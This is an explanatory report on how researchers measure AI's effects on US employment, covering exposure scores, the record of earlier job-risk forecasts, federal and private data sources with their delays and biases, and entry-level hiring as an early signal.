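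Actual use agrees with theoretical ratings of which tasks AI can help with. Tasks rated 1 account for 68 percent of Claude's use, and tasks rated 0 account for 3 percent. The ratings are therefore fairly good for identifying tasks that people will not use an LLM for, but much worse for identifying tasks that they already use one for.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their score with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024 to 2034. An occupation's projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 additional points of observed exposure. The theoretical score alone showed no such relationship. This modestly supports counting actual use, but the projections are not a fully independent check, because BLS said in a presentation on generative AI that its staff had used published exposure scores to pick occupations for closer study.

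### Use that replaces and use that assists

Observed exposure gives automated use twice the weight of assisting use because automation seems more likely to reduce the need for workers. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) describes how Anthropic distinguishes the two. Assisting use, which researchers often call augmentation, includes asking Claude to check or improve finished work, refining a draft with it over several rounds, and learning about a subject. In automated use, Claude does the task with little human involvement. Often a company's software sends the work to Claude directly.

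There is some evidence that the distinction matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment changes in their payroll data were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work.

But the split describes how a person and a model interact, and an employer's staffing decision may not follow from it. When a senior lawyer spends an hour revising a contract with Claude, that counts as assistance in the usage data. If a junior colleague would previously have written the first draft, though, the firm may now need one fewer junior. Conversely, a bookkeeper who automates data entry may spend the freed hours advising clients and become more valuable to the firm. Half weight for assisting use may be too low for beginners, whose work often consists of drafts for someone more senior.

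### The Bureau's exposure categories

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau published its own classification of occupations by AI exposure, alongside new job projections for 2025 to 2035 (BLS, *Employment Projections*, 2026). The classification combines several outside measures, some theoretical and some based on observed use, into four groups (BLS, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, 2026). The technology news site TechInformed reports that three of the five sources are theoretical, while the other two draw on usage data from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The groups run from low to very high, and the highest contains 206 detailed occupations.

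Combining sources makes the classification less dependent on any one company or method. It also gives researchers and state agencies a common list that none of them chose to suit their results. California already had a tracker, launched in July, that followed unemployment claims by AI exposure. The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) welcomed the Bureau's categories as another tool for this work.

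However, the categories do not separate automation from assistance, and the Bureau warns against reading them as forecasts of job losses. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high group, but the Bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by 5 percent, or about 142,000, by 2035 and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4 percent, slightly more than employment as a whole. The Upjohn Institute, a labour research organisation, reports in *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) that its economists divided occupations into four groups by their own exposure measure. The Bureau's projections showed growth in all four, including the most exposed.

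The categories are also relative, so an occupation can stay in the moderate group while AI becomes able to do far more of its work, as long as the same happens in other occupations. The categories are useful for choosing which jobs to compare, but not for tracking how much work AI can do over time.

### The record of earlier lists

Some of the lists economists have made of threatened jobs are now old enough to test. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder published an estimate that employers could move roughly a quarter of US jobs abroad. He classed jobs as safe if they needed face-to-face contact or presence at a particular place. Massenkoff and McCrory note that a decade later, employment had grown at a healthy rate in most of the jobs he classed as vulnerable.

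Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation "in the next 10 to 20 years" became much more famous. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) traced how they reached it. At a workshop in Oxford in 2013, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts labelled 37 of 70 occupations as fully automatable and the rest as not. A statistical model then linked those labels to nine job characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity, and assigned a probability of automation to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk.

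The share of workers classed as high risk depends heavily on that cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculated that it would have been 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and only 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9. The model also gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had argued that dexterity makes jobs harder to automate.

Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of personal care aides, an occupation rated high-risk, nearly doubled to more than 2 million. The full set of probabilities had a clearer link with slower growth, but most of that link disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation's work was routine, which economists had been measuring for years. Frey and Osborne wrote that they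 were estimating what technology could replace, not predicting how many jobs employers would automate, but most people who quoted the 47 percent left that out.

Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, tested several lists on the same period, 2010 to 2019. The measure is the share of the differences in growth between occupations that each list can account for, where 100 percent would be a perfect fit:

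| List | Share of differences in growth explained |
|---|---|
| Risk of moving abroad (Blinder, averaged with a similar index by Jensen and Kletzer) | 6.5% |
| Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities | 18.5% |
| The Bureau's projections | 25.6% |
| The Bureau's projections and Frey and Osborne together | about 34% |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities do much better in Atalay's test than in Coelli and Borland's, where they alone explained only 2.4 percent of the differences. Atalay used a longer period and appears to have used broader occupational groups, which probably reduced some of the noise. Even the best combination left about two thirds of the differences unexplained.

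The Bureau's projections do best in the table, partly because they cover more than technology. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, a study of workers' moves between occupations, describes the six steps behind them. The Bureau projects the labour force, then economic growth, then spending by consumers, businesses and governments, then each industry's output, and then the number of workers each industry needs. Finally, it divides those workers among occupations using a table of each industry's staffing, which analysts adjust for expected changes, including new technology.

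According to BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024, the Bureau correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time. But most occupations grow when total employment is rising, so predicting growth for almost all of them would also score well. Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole is harder. A coin toss would be right about half the time, and the Bureau was right 67 percent of the time in its evaluation for 2012 to 2022, 57 percent for 2006 to 2016, and 52 percent for 2008 to 2018.

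The Bureau also compares its projections with those of a naive model, which its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes as any model that is simple to estimate and needs no sophisticated system. For 2012 to 2022, the Bureau's total error across detailed occupations was 17.1, against 17.8 for a naive model based on occupations' shares of employment. The Bureau was more accurate than the naive model for 432 occupations and less accurate for 316. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly judge that the official forecasts get the direction right but have added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999) found that the Bureau had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately, but that its accuracy had not improved over time.

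Extrapolation is hard to beat in ordinary decades, but it fails when a trend breaks, which is when a warning would be useful. In 2010 the Bureau projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

The better of these lists contained some information about which occupations would grow more slowly than others, which is enough to choose jobs to watch more closely. None of the lists would have justified telling people in a particular occupation that their jobs were about to disappear.

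It's too early to test AI exposure scores over a full decade, but *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) is a first attempt, covering 2019 to 2024. Occupations at moderate or high risk on Frey and Osborne's list had weaker employment than those at low risk. In occupations where people could use Copilot for much of the work, employment and wages grew. ChatGPT was available for only the last two of those five years, and the pandemic disrupted the first two, so the comparison is weak evidence of AI's eventual effects. It does show that a list made for one technology can be a poor guide to the next. Frey and Osborne rated writing and programming as fairly safe, and both are now among the most exposed kinds of work.

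### Where exposure scores go wrong

Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure score counts only use of Claude. It leaves out ChatGPT, which had reached 10 percent of the world's population by July 2025, according to an estimate cited by Broady and colleagues. People use Claude heavily for coding, which probably helps explain why programmers rank first. An occupation whose workers prefer ChatGPT could appear to have almost no exposure.

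AI that runs inside a company's own software is even harder to track. The Anthropic data include companies that connect their systems directly to Claude, which is partly why customer service ranks so high. But if a bank runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has any record of it. This gap could grow as AI begins to replace more work, because a company that automates a whole process has less need for employees to use a chatbot.

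Usage data reported as shares can mislead in another way. If requests about accounting rise by half while all requests triple, accounting's share halves, even though accountants are using AI more. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, found a clear case of this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. During the summer of 2024, the Claude models' share of comparisons fell from 34.6 to 16.4 percent, mainly because new models had joined. Their success rate against the same opponents hardly changed. The researchers want providers to publish the totals behind such shares, which would show whether a category's own count or the overall total had changed.

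Task lists also go out of date. Coelli and Borland wanted to compare Frey and Osborne's probabilities with a standard index of routine work, but the index relies on job descriptions from the 1970s. It had no values for 35 of their 701 occupations, mostly in information technology and medicine, because those occupations emerged later. Existing jobs change too. If the rental office assistant stops answering emails and starts supervising the software that does, a score based on the old task list no longer fits the job.

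The ratings become outdated even faster. Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 scheme assumed an LLM that could process no more than 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. LLMs passed both limits long ago. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) tried to address this by having AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do at five stages of its development, from the tools available before ChatGPT to agents that complete whole tasks with little supervision. For customer service representatives, the estimated share rose from about 50 percent with early chatbots to more than 80 percent with models that can reason step by step.

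However, updating the scores can move occupations in or out of the exposed group, so the group's total employment can change even if no occupation gains or loses jobs. A careful analyst would report results for both a fixed version of the scores and the updated one.

The hardest problem is that a high score can go with more jobs as well as fewer, as in the example of the translation agency whose orders tripled. An average score also leaves out how exposure is spread within a job, which matters too. Two occupations can both score 0.5, one because AI can do half of the tasks completely and the other because it can help a little with everything. Massenkoff and McCrory cite Hampole and colleagues, who argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that concentration in a few tasks can offset this, presumably because workers can turn to the others. They also cite a model by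 Gans and Goldfarb in which employment may not respond until AI has reached every task.

Massenkoff and McCrory deal with this uncertainty by comparing only the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure. This sharpens the contrast, but the two groups differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The exposed workers earn 47 percent more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so anything else that hurts well-paid office work will affect them more.

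Including or excluding a single occupation can change the result. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a news story from May 2026, reported on 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI before it published its new categories. Their combined employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing quickly along with the rest of healthcare, the fall was 1.6 percent. A reasonable argument for excluding them is that the healthcare boom has little to do with AI. But someone who wanted a smaller fall could find an equally reasonable argument for excluding an occupation that shrank for other reasons. The only reliable protection is to settle the list before the employment figures arrive.

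## What each data source records and how late it arrives

After researchers choose which occupations to watch, they have to count the people in them. The ideal dataset would cover every worker each month and record their age, occupation, pay, and job start and end dates. The United States has no such dataset, only many partial ones. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes each of them.

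The table compares seven data sources. To indicate how detailed each source is, one column shows roughly how many records it would hold for 100,000 workers of similar age in one occupation.

| Source | Coverage | Occupation and age | Hires and separations | Pay | Records for 100,000 workers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | About 60,000 sampled households | Both | Only by linking a person's monthly answers | For part of the sample | About 30 | About a week after the month ends |
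| American Community Survey (ACS) | About 1% of the population a year | Both | No | Income over the past 12 months | About 1,000 | About nine months after the year ends |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Employees of hundreds of thousands of employers | Occupation only | No | Yes | No split by age | Six months to a year |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | About 16,000 workplaces | Neither | Yes | No | No split by either | About five weeks after the month ends |
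| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Nearly all employees in the unemployment insurance system | Age only | Yes | Yes | No split by occupation | Four to six months |
| Unemployment insurance claims | People who file for benefits | Varies by state | Job losses only | No | Depends on who files | About a week |
| ADP sample | 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees | Both, but about 30% of job titles are missing | Yes | Base pay only | 2,000 to 3,000 | One to two months |

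The CPS figure is low because not every sampled household responds. About 41,000 do each month, according to PolicyRisk's *Bureau Seeks to Keep Polling 60K Homes Monthly*, a summary of an official notice. If those households include 50,000 workers, each worker represents about 3,300 of the roughly 164 million employed people, so the survey would include about 30 people from a group of 100,000 workers. The ADP sample includes one in every 33 to 47 US workers, so it would include 2,000 to 3,000 of the same group if they were spread evenly across employers, which they rarely are.

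### Household surveys

The CPS is the only fast source that includes self-employed people and those who have stopped looking for work, but fewer households are answering it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports a response rate of 64.0 percent in November 2025, the lowest on record, compared with an average of 68.4 percent over the previous twelve months. Six years earlier, the response rates for most groups of households in the sample were 80 to 85 percent.

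A lower response rate makes estimates noisier, and biases them if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. In September 2026, Newsroom America summarized Census Bureau research which found that nonresponse had biased the survey's income and poverty estimates for six years. This makes a bias in estimates of employment by occupation more plausible, but doesn't establish one.

The survey also has no data for October 2025, because the federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12 and the Bureau did not collect the missing answers afterward. Rodgers notes in *A Missing Piece* that this is the only gap in the public monthly series since 1976.

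The CPS interviews each household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, and then interviews it for four more. Researchers link these interviews to see who found a job, lost one or changed occupation. Because the October 2025 survey is missing, they can't link September to October or October to November of that year, or compare the same people between October 2025 and the October before or after. The eight groups of households due for interview that month will have at most seven interviews instead of eight, and the last group won't finish until early 2027. The October survey also normally includes extra questions on education, which would have helped show whether young people without work had gone back to study.

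Even when the links are complete, the data can lose people who are new to the job market, because the survey follows addresses rather than people. A graduate who gives up on finding work and moves back in with their parents drops out of the linked data at the point researchers want to observe.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer the Current Population Survey online. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) reports a trial in 2026 and changes to the survey itself in 2027 and 2028. The online option may bring some households back. However, people may describe their work differently on a web form than to an interviewer, so the switch could create a small jump in the series while analysts are looking for an effect of AI.

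The ACS sample is far larger and would be big enough to study many occupations by age. However, the survey is annual, and its totals depend on the Census Bureau's population estimates. The Bureau changed how it estimates international migration for the 2024 survey. It advised users to compare percentages and averages rather than totals where possible, but most displacement indicators are changes in totals.

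### Surveys and records from employers

OEWS has the best occupational detail of any official source, but each estimate combines three years of responses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) concludes that it can therefore measure changes only over three-year periods. If employment in an occupation held steady for two years and then fell 9 percent, a simple three-year average would fall only 3 percent. The Bureau's actual method is more complicated, but any such pooling blurs a recent drop. The Daily Herald's reported one-year fall of 0.2 percent in exposed occupations probably comes from this survey, so it deserves less weight than it appears to.

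JOLTS measures hires and separations directly and soon after they happen, but its sample is small and it reports them only by industry, not by occupation. If banks stopped recruiting customer service staff but took on more advisers, total hiring in finance might not change.

The monthly payroll survey behind the headline job figures has the same limitation, even though it covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Its estimates can also change substantially when the Bureau aligns them with employers' tax filings once a year. This revision removed 598,000 jobs, or 0.4 percent, from the total for March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Benchmark Revisions* (2025). The preliminary estimate had been a reduction of 818,000. The loss of 300,000 jobs in the earlier example of cut hiring across a group of 10 million workers is about half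 the size of the final revision. Users who spoke to GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, said that occasional large revisions make the jobs report less useful for timely decisions.

QWI has almost no sampling problem because employers report each employee's pay to their state every quarter. The Census Bureau uses Social Security numbers to link those reports over time, so the underlying records can show a person leaving one employer, going without work and starting another job. The public tables give hires, separations and earnings by age, and the Census Bureau updates past quarters as late reports arrive.

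The records don't include occupation, so researchers have to compare industries by their exposure to AI, even though every industry mixes exposed and unexposed jobs. Contracting out can also distort these comparisons. In the 1990s, US manufacturers moved so many production jobs to staffing agencies that it affected whether such jobs in manufacturing appeared to be rising or falling. Similarly, if a bank handed its call centre to an outside company today, banking jobs would appear to disappear even if they had only moved to another industry. Most of the records also lack hours, so a drop in someone's earnings could mean lower pay or a shorter week.

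Unemployment insurance claims are the fastest official figures. California's tracker of claims by AI exposure would show a wave of layoffs among programmers within weeks, but not a fall in hiring. Even people who qualify often don't file. Beech cites a Bureau estimate that most unemployed people in 2022 did not apply. Some did not know they qualified, and some employers discourage filing because claims can raise their taxes.

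None of the employer data cover freelance translators, illustrators and writers, whose work is exposed to AI. Tax records that include them can take one to two years to become usable. The employer data are also slow to show new kinds of job, because the government rarely updates its list of occupations. Data scientists got their own category in 2018, and the next revision is due in 2028. Until then, someone who leaves a shrinking occupation for a new one may be counted in a residual category such as "all other".

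### The ADP payroll sample

Much of the debate relies on the ADP sample because it combines detail on age and occupation with speed better than any official source. ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a subset that starts in January 2021 and includes only full-time workers under 70.

Because the sample follows the same firms throughout, changes in ADP's client list don't show up as job growth or decline. But firms that survive for five years tend to do well, and employment in this sample grew faster than in the country as a whole. The sample also has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. If entry-level jobs exposed to AI moved from large companies to new small ones, the sample would show the jobs lost at the large companies but not those added at the new ones.

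About 30 percent of job titles are missing. The researchers fill each gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one. This works for someone who stays in the same job, but it obscures when someone changed occupations, and it can't fill gaps for workers with no recorded title. They report that filling the gaps hardly affects their descriptive findings. Their estimates that adjust for conditions at each firm changed more when they improved the data processing.

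The ADP sample and the ACS give very different estimates of the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs among the youngest workers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample and 2.2 points in the ACS, where the margin of error includes zero. The estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but far apart for education, health and public administration. The ACS's new population weights explain some of the overall difference, since the ACS gap rises to 4.7 points without weights.

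The payroll figures are therefore fairly credible evidence of the direction of change in office work, but weak evidence of the size of that change nationally. ADP does not release the records, so outside researchers can't re-examine them, although Stanford publishes occupation-level results each month. ADP also hides its clients' identities, so no one can check whether the firms that hired fewer beginners were the ones that had adopted AI.

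### Job advertisements and applications

The National Labor Exchange, which state workforce agencies run with an employers' association, updates its database of online job advertisements daily, and the advertisements often include pay ranges. The database misses jobs that people get through referrals, internal promotion or word of mouth. The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* also notes that data from an online platform describe job search on that platform, which may not match the labour market as a whole.

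Beech cites a 2024 analysis which found that 18 to 22 percent of online listings were "ghost jobs", which companies had no intention of filling. AI seems to be adding to them by making advertisements quick to write. A rise in ghost jobs can hide a fall in demand for workers. For example, if genuine vacancies fall by 10 percent, from 80 to 72, while ghost jobs rise from 20 to 28, the total number of advertisements stays at 100.

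AI lets applicants write a tailored letter for every vacancy with little effort. If 100 people each apply for 20 of 50 available jobs, the average vacancy attracts 40 applications. If AI tools let each person apply 60 times, including repeat applications to reposted jobs, the average rises to 120, even though the numbers of jobseekers and jobs haven't changed. A rise in applications per vacancy is therefore poor evidence of falling demand for workers. Employers who receive too many similar letters may also turn to referrals, which would reduce job advertisements without reducing hiring.

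Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, record job titles and career moves that payroll data lack. But people write them for recruiters and update them when they choose. Someone who loses a job may leave the old entry open for months, and a graduate working in a café may not list that job. Profiles are therefore likely to undercount the moves that would reveal displacement.

### Online discussion as a leading indicator

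If workers talk about a new tool before their employers change staffing, the talk itself might give a warning. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts*, tested this idea in November 2025. They measured monthly discussion of large language models in news articles and on the forum site Reddit, using a collection that labels each item with the occupation of the people using the model. They then compared the volume of discussion with four outcomes in thirteen broad occupational groups:

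- the number of job advertisements, from an index by the job site Indeed
- net hiring, meaning job starts minus job endings, divided by the number of people in the occupation
- how long people stayed in new jobs
- how long people spent between jobs

The last three came from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles.

Their main method was a Granger test, which asks whether one series helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. It compares two equations:

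Yₜ = a + α₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + αₚYₜ₋ₚ + error

Yₜ = b + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + βₚYₜ₋ₚ + γ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + γₚXₜ₋ₚ + error

Here Y is an outcome such as net hiring, X is the amount of discussion and p is the number of past months included. If the second equation fits much better, earlier discussion helps predict Y. This is all that "causality" means when the word is used for this test, as it often is. As a second check, the researchers trained both kinds of equation on ten months of data, forecast one and three months ahead, then moved the ten-month window forward and repeated the process.

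Reddit discussion helped predict outcomes one to seven months later, depending on the occupation and the measure. The results were most consistent for net hiring, where discussion mostly came one to three months before changes in six occupational groups, including business, computing and education. Discussion preceded changes in job advertisements by about a month in healthcare and five months in computing. Adding Reddit data improved one-month forecasts of advertisements in eight of the thirteen groups. Cao and colleagues conclude that online discussion is a reliable leading indicator.

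The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The formal tests cover only the 25 months from June 2022 to June 2024, and an equation with seven months of lags has 15 coefficients to estimate. Thirteen groups, four outcomes, two sources and seven lags also make 728 possible tests, of which about 36 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if discussion predicted nothing. The description of the methods mentions no correction for the number of tests. The results for education are also unclear, because one passage reports a lag of about seven months for job advertisements and another reports a response within one month.

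The outcome measures also have problems. The program that assigned LinkedIn jobs to occupations was right 74 percent of the time. The measure of time between jobs excludes people who haven't found another job. A Granger test alone doesn't show whether a surge of discussion comes before growth or decline.

Online discussion of AI grew during the same two years that job advertisements fell from their post-pandemic peak, a fall partly caused by higher interest rates. Two series with strong trends can seem to predict each other even when they are unrelated. Online discussion might suggest which occupations to examine next, but researchers would need to test it on later data and count the false alarms before using it as a warning.

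### Employers' own accounts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps the best-known US count of the reasons companies give for job cuts. It attributed about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025 to AI.

Employers in New York must notify the state before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the notice form has asked whether technology or automation was a reason. In the first months, no employer said it was. The contrast with the Challenger count suggests that employers' answers depend a good deal on their audience. A company announcing cuts to investors may want credit for using AI, but it has little to gain from reporting automation on a government form.

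The Congressional Research Service explains why companies might overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI can make a company look innovative when the real reason is weak sales, earlier overhiring or a change in government policy, which critics call "AI-washing". Other companies may play down AI because they fear a tax on automation or expect their staff to resist it.

An honest employer can also give a reason for layoffs that leaves out AI's role. Suppose a small translation agency loses its customers to a rival that uses AI and dismisses half its staff. It would truthfully report falling sales as the reason, although AI caused the losses.

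Measuring displacement by employers' explanations for layoffs can miss many lost jobs, as earlier data on trade suggest. From 2004 to 2011, employers surveyed by the Bureau of Labor Statistics about mass layoffs attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad. Later research associated imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period, almost seven times as many. The first figure covers only large layoffs, while the second also includes jobs that employers never filled and losses at firms that lost business to imports.

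Layoff notices cover even less. Federal law requires them only from larger employers, and they leave out remote workers and contractors. Companies send them to state and local governments, which do not pass them to any federal agency. Most importantly, the notices list only people who are losing jobs, so they miss cuts in hiring, such as an employer reducing its intake of beginners from 6,000 to 3,000.

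Surveys of executives can record hiring plans. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, but the executives expected on average that it would reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. These expectations may be an early signal, though executives have not yet been shown to predict AI's effects correctly.

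The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks companies every two weeks about their use of AI. Since 2025, it has also asked whether AI is raising or lowering their total employment. Its response rate is lower than those of the main employer surveys. The Census Bureau could link the answers to its records of each firm's workforce, but Beech reports that the bureau has not linked them to what happens to individual workers.

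### Proposals for new federal data

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The last figure would be the most valuable, because layoff counts miss those jobs. It would also be the hardest to report truthfully, since an employer would have to judge which vacancies would have existed without AI.

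Beech lists two other bipartisan bills that would require new federal data, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Any of the three bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it. The Department of Labor has also announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analysis of jobs displaced by AI. The hub was still at the planning stage in August 2026.

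Other proposals would improve existing surveys. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) recommends a larger CPS sample, which the government last increased in 2001, and extra questions on AI and entry-level work. Doubling the sample would make national estimates more precise, but it would still include only about 60 respondents from a group of 100,000 workers. Questions about AI use would show which workers have the tools but not why an employer left a post empty, and employees often don't know which systems their employer has bought.

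Some senators want JOLTS to record occupations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. This would address the survey's main weakness, but its sample of 16,000 workplaces is small to divide among hundreds of occupations. The Foundation, a think tank, suggests looking for an alternative. Its *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* also proposes that the government arrange access to data from ADP, LinkedIn, Indeed and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. That would be quicker than building a new survey, though each company's data would be skewed toward its own customers.

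Adding job titles and hours to the wage reports employers already send to states looks like the most useful change for tracking displacement. A growing number of states collect some of this information. If every state collected both, the records behind QWI could show hires by age and occupation for nearly every employee in the country. The records would still arrive four to six months late and leave out freelancers. State agencies would also have to convert millions of inconsistent job titles into standard occupations.

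## Entry-level hiring as a signal

Even without better wage records, several existing sources can show whether employers are hiring fewer young people for work exposed to AI. In theory, this hiring should fall before total employment does. The most detailed evidence that it has fallen comes from one company's payroll records. US government data mostly show a change in the same direction, but not of the same size.

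### Why beginners may come first

An employer that needs less labour can stop hiring with almost no expense or disruption. Dismissing people can lead to severance pay, legal disputes and low morale, and the company loses what they had learned on the job. Not hiring is also easier to reverse. If a new AI tool disappoints, a manager can advertise the vacant post a few months later, but can't easily get back an experienced employee who has left.

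Hiring may even fall before AI can do the work. Suppose a trainee costs a company a net $20,000 in the first year and earns it a net $10,000 in each later year. The company needs three years to break even. If its managers expect AI to take over the job in two years, they have a reason not to hire the trainee.

Beginners also depend more on codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from books, while experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. In OPB's news report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI competes mainly with codified knowledge. A chatbot can state the depreciation rules that a new accountant knows, but a senior accountant also knows from experience which clients' figures need a second look.

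Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles on how much each relies on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Since November 2022, employment of young workers has grown more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers has grown faster in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. But they report that the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may partly reflect a weaker job market for graduates in general.

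AI may not always displace beginners first, because it can also make them more useful. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents and helped novices most. An employer could respond by hiring novices in place of more expensive experienced staff.

Job advertisements also give a mixed picture. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and estimated the share of work in each that AI could speed up. Average exposure fell during 2023, and advertisements for senior jobs adjusted earlier than those for junior jobs. Employers mainly shifted their senior advertisements towards less exposed jobs, while for junior posts they also rewrote the tasks. Because the study measures advertisements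 rather than hiring, it doesn't show that senior workers lost out first, but it does suggest that a warning system should track senior jobs as well as entry-level ones.

### From payroll records to a hiring signal

Researchers sort workers by age and by the exposure of their occupation, then track each group's headcount, hires and separations. Birthdays complicate the arithmetic, because people enter and leave an age group without changing jobs. For workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations:

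change in headcount = hires − separations + workers who turn 22 − workers who turn 26 + net moves from less exposed jobs at the same employer

About a quarter of the workers in a four-year age group age out of it each year, so the group's headcount responds to hiring much faster than a whole occupation's does. Suppose 10,000 young people work in a set of jobs exposed to AI. Each year half of them age out of the group or leave the jobs, and employers normally hire 5,000 people to replace them. Employers then cut hiring to 4,000 a year and keep it there.

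| | Hires in the year | Headcount at year end | Hires as a share of headcount at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Year 1 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 40% |
| Year 2 | 4,000 | 8,500 | 44% |
| Year 3 | 4,000 | 8,250 | 47% |

Headcount falls 10 percent in the first year. In the earlier example of a whole occupation, a larger cut in hiring reduced headcount by only 3 percent.

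The hiring rate in the last column drops at first and then recovers because the group has shrunk, even though employers are still hiring a fifth fewer people. Someone who looked only at the rate in year 3 might conclude that the problem was nearly over. The number of hires isn't misleading in this way because it isn't divided by the size of the group.

In the ADP sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker is on a firm's payroll in one month but was not the month before, and a separation when a worker on the payroll one month is not on it the next. They add up twelve months of each and divide each total by the group's headcount a year earlier. Because the sample includes only people with positive earnings, someone who takes a month of unpaid leave would probably count as one separation and one hire.

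The records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) contain only quarterly pay, so the Census Bureau has to infer hires from the quarters in which an employer paid someone. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)*, a technical guide, gives several definitions:

| Measure | Pay from the same employer |
|---|---|
| All hires | None last quarter, some this quarter |
| Hires still employed at quarter end | None last quarter, some this quarter and next |
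| Hires into full-quarter jobs | None in one quarter, some in each of the next three |

A separate count of new hires leaves out anyone who worked for the same employer in the previous four quarters, such as a seasonal worker who returns each summer.

Suppose a company hires 100 people in the spring, 40 of them for projects that finish before the end of June. It has 100 total hires and 60 quarter-end hires. The next year, it replaces 20 of the lasting jobs with short projects. Total hires are still 100, but quarter-end hires fall by a third, to 40. Young people often take short jobs, so an unchanged hiring total could easily hide a loss of entry-level jobs that lead to careers.

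The Bureau recommends the quarter-end measure because very short jobs add noise. This measure takes a further quarter to produce, since the calculation needs the next quarter's pay. It also separates short jobs from longer ones imperfectly, since a two-week job that starts on June 25 counts as lasting to quarter end, while a ten-week job that starts on April 5 does not.

### The age of an occupation

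Long before the current research on AI, economists had a simpler indicator of an occupation's decline, the average age of its workers. Autor and Dorn argued that this age should rise as an occupation declines, for three reasons. Experienced workers stay because their skills are worth less elsewhere. Young people don't enter because they have less to lose by choosing another field. Employers also direct their hiring of young people towards growing occupations.

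A study of 330 US occupations covered 1980 to 2005, when the average age of all workers rose by about 3.3 years. For each percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, the average age of its workers rose by an additional 0.78 years, and the share under 30 fell by an additional 2.7 percentage points. Occupations with more routine work in 1980 also aged faster.

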